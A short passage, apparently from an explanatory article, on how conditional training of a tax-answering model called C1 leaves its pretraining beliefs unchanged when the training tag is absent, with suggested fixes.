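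The model also keeps the readings it absorbed in pretraining. At the lowest learning rate in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, training didn't change the model's beliefs when the tag was absent. Conditional training is meant to work this way, but it therefore doesn't correct what the model already learned. If C1 learned the lawsuit reading from old articles, it could follow *Safdieh* perfectly whenever the ruling was in the prompt and still tell a New Yorker "no" when it wasn't. Developers can have the program add the governing reading to every question about a penalty, or train C1 to ask for the date and where the taxpayer lives.
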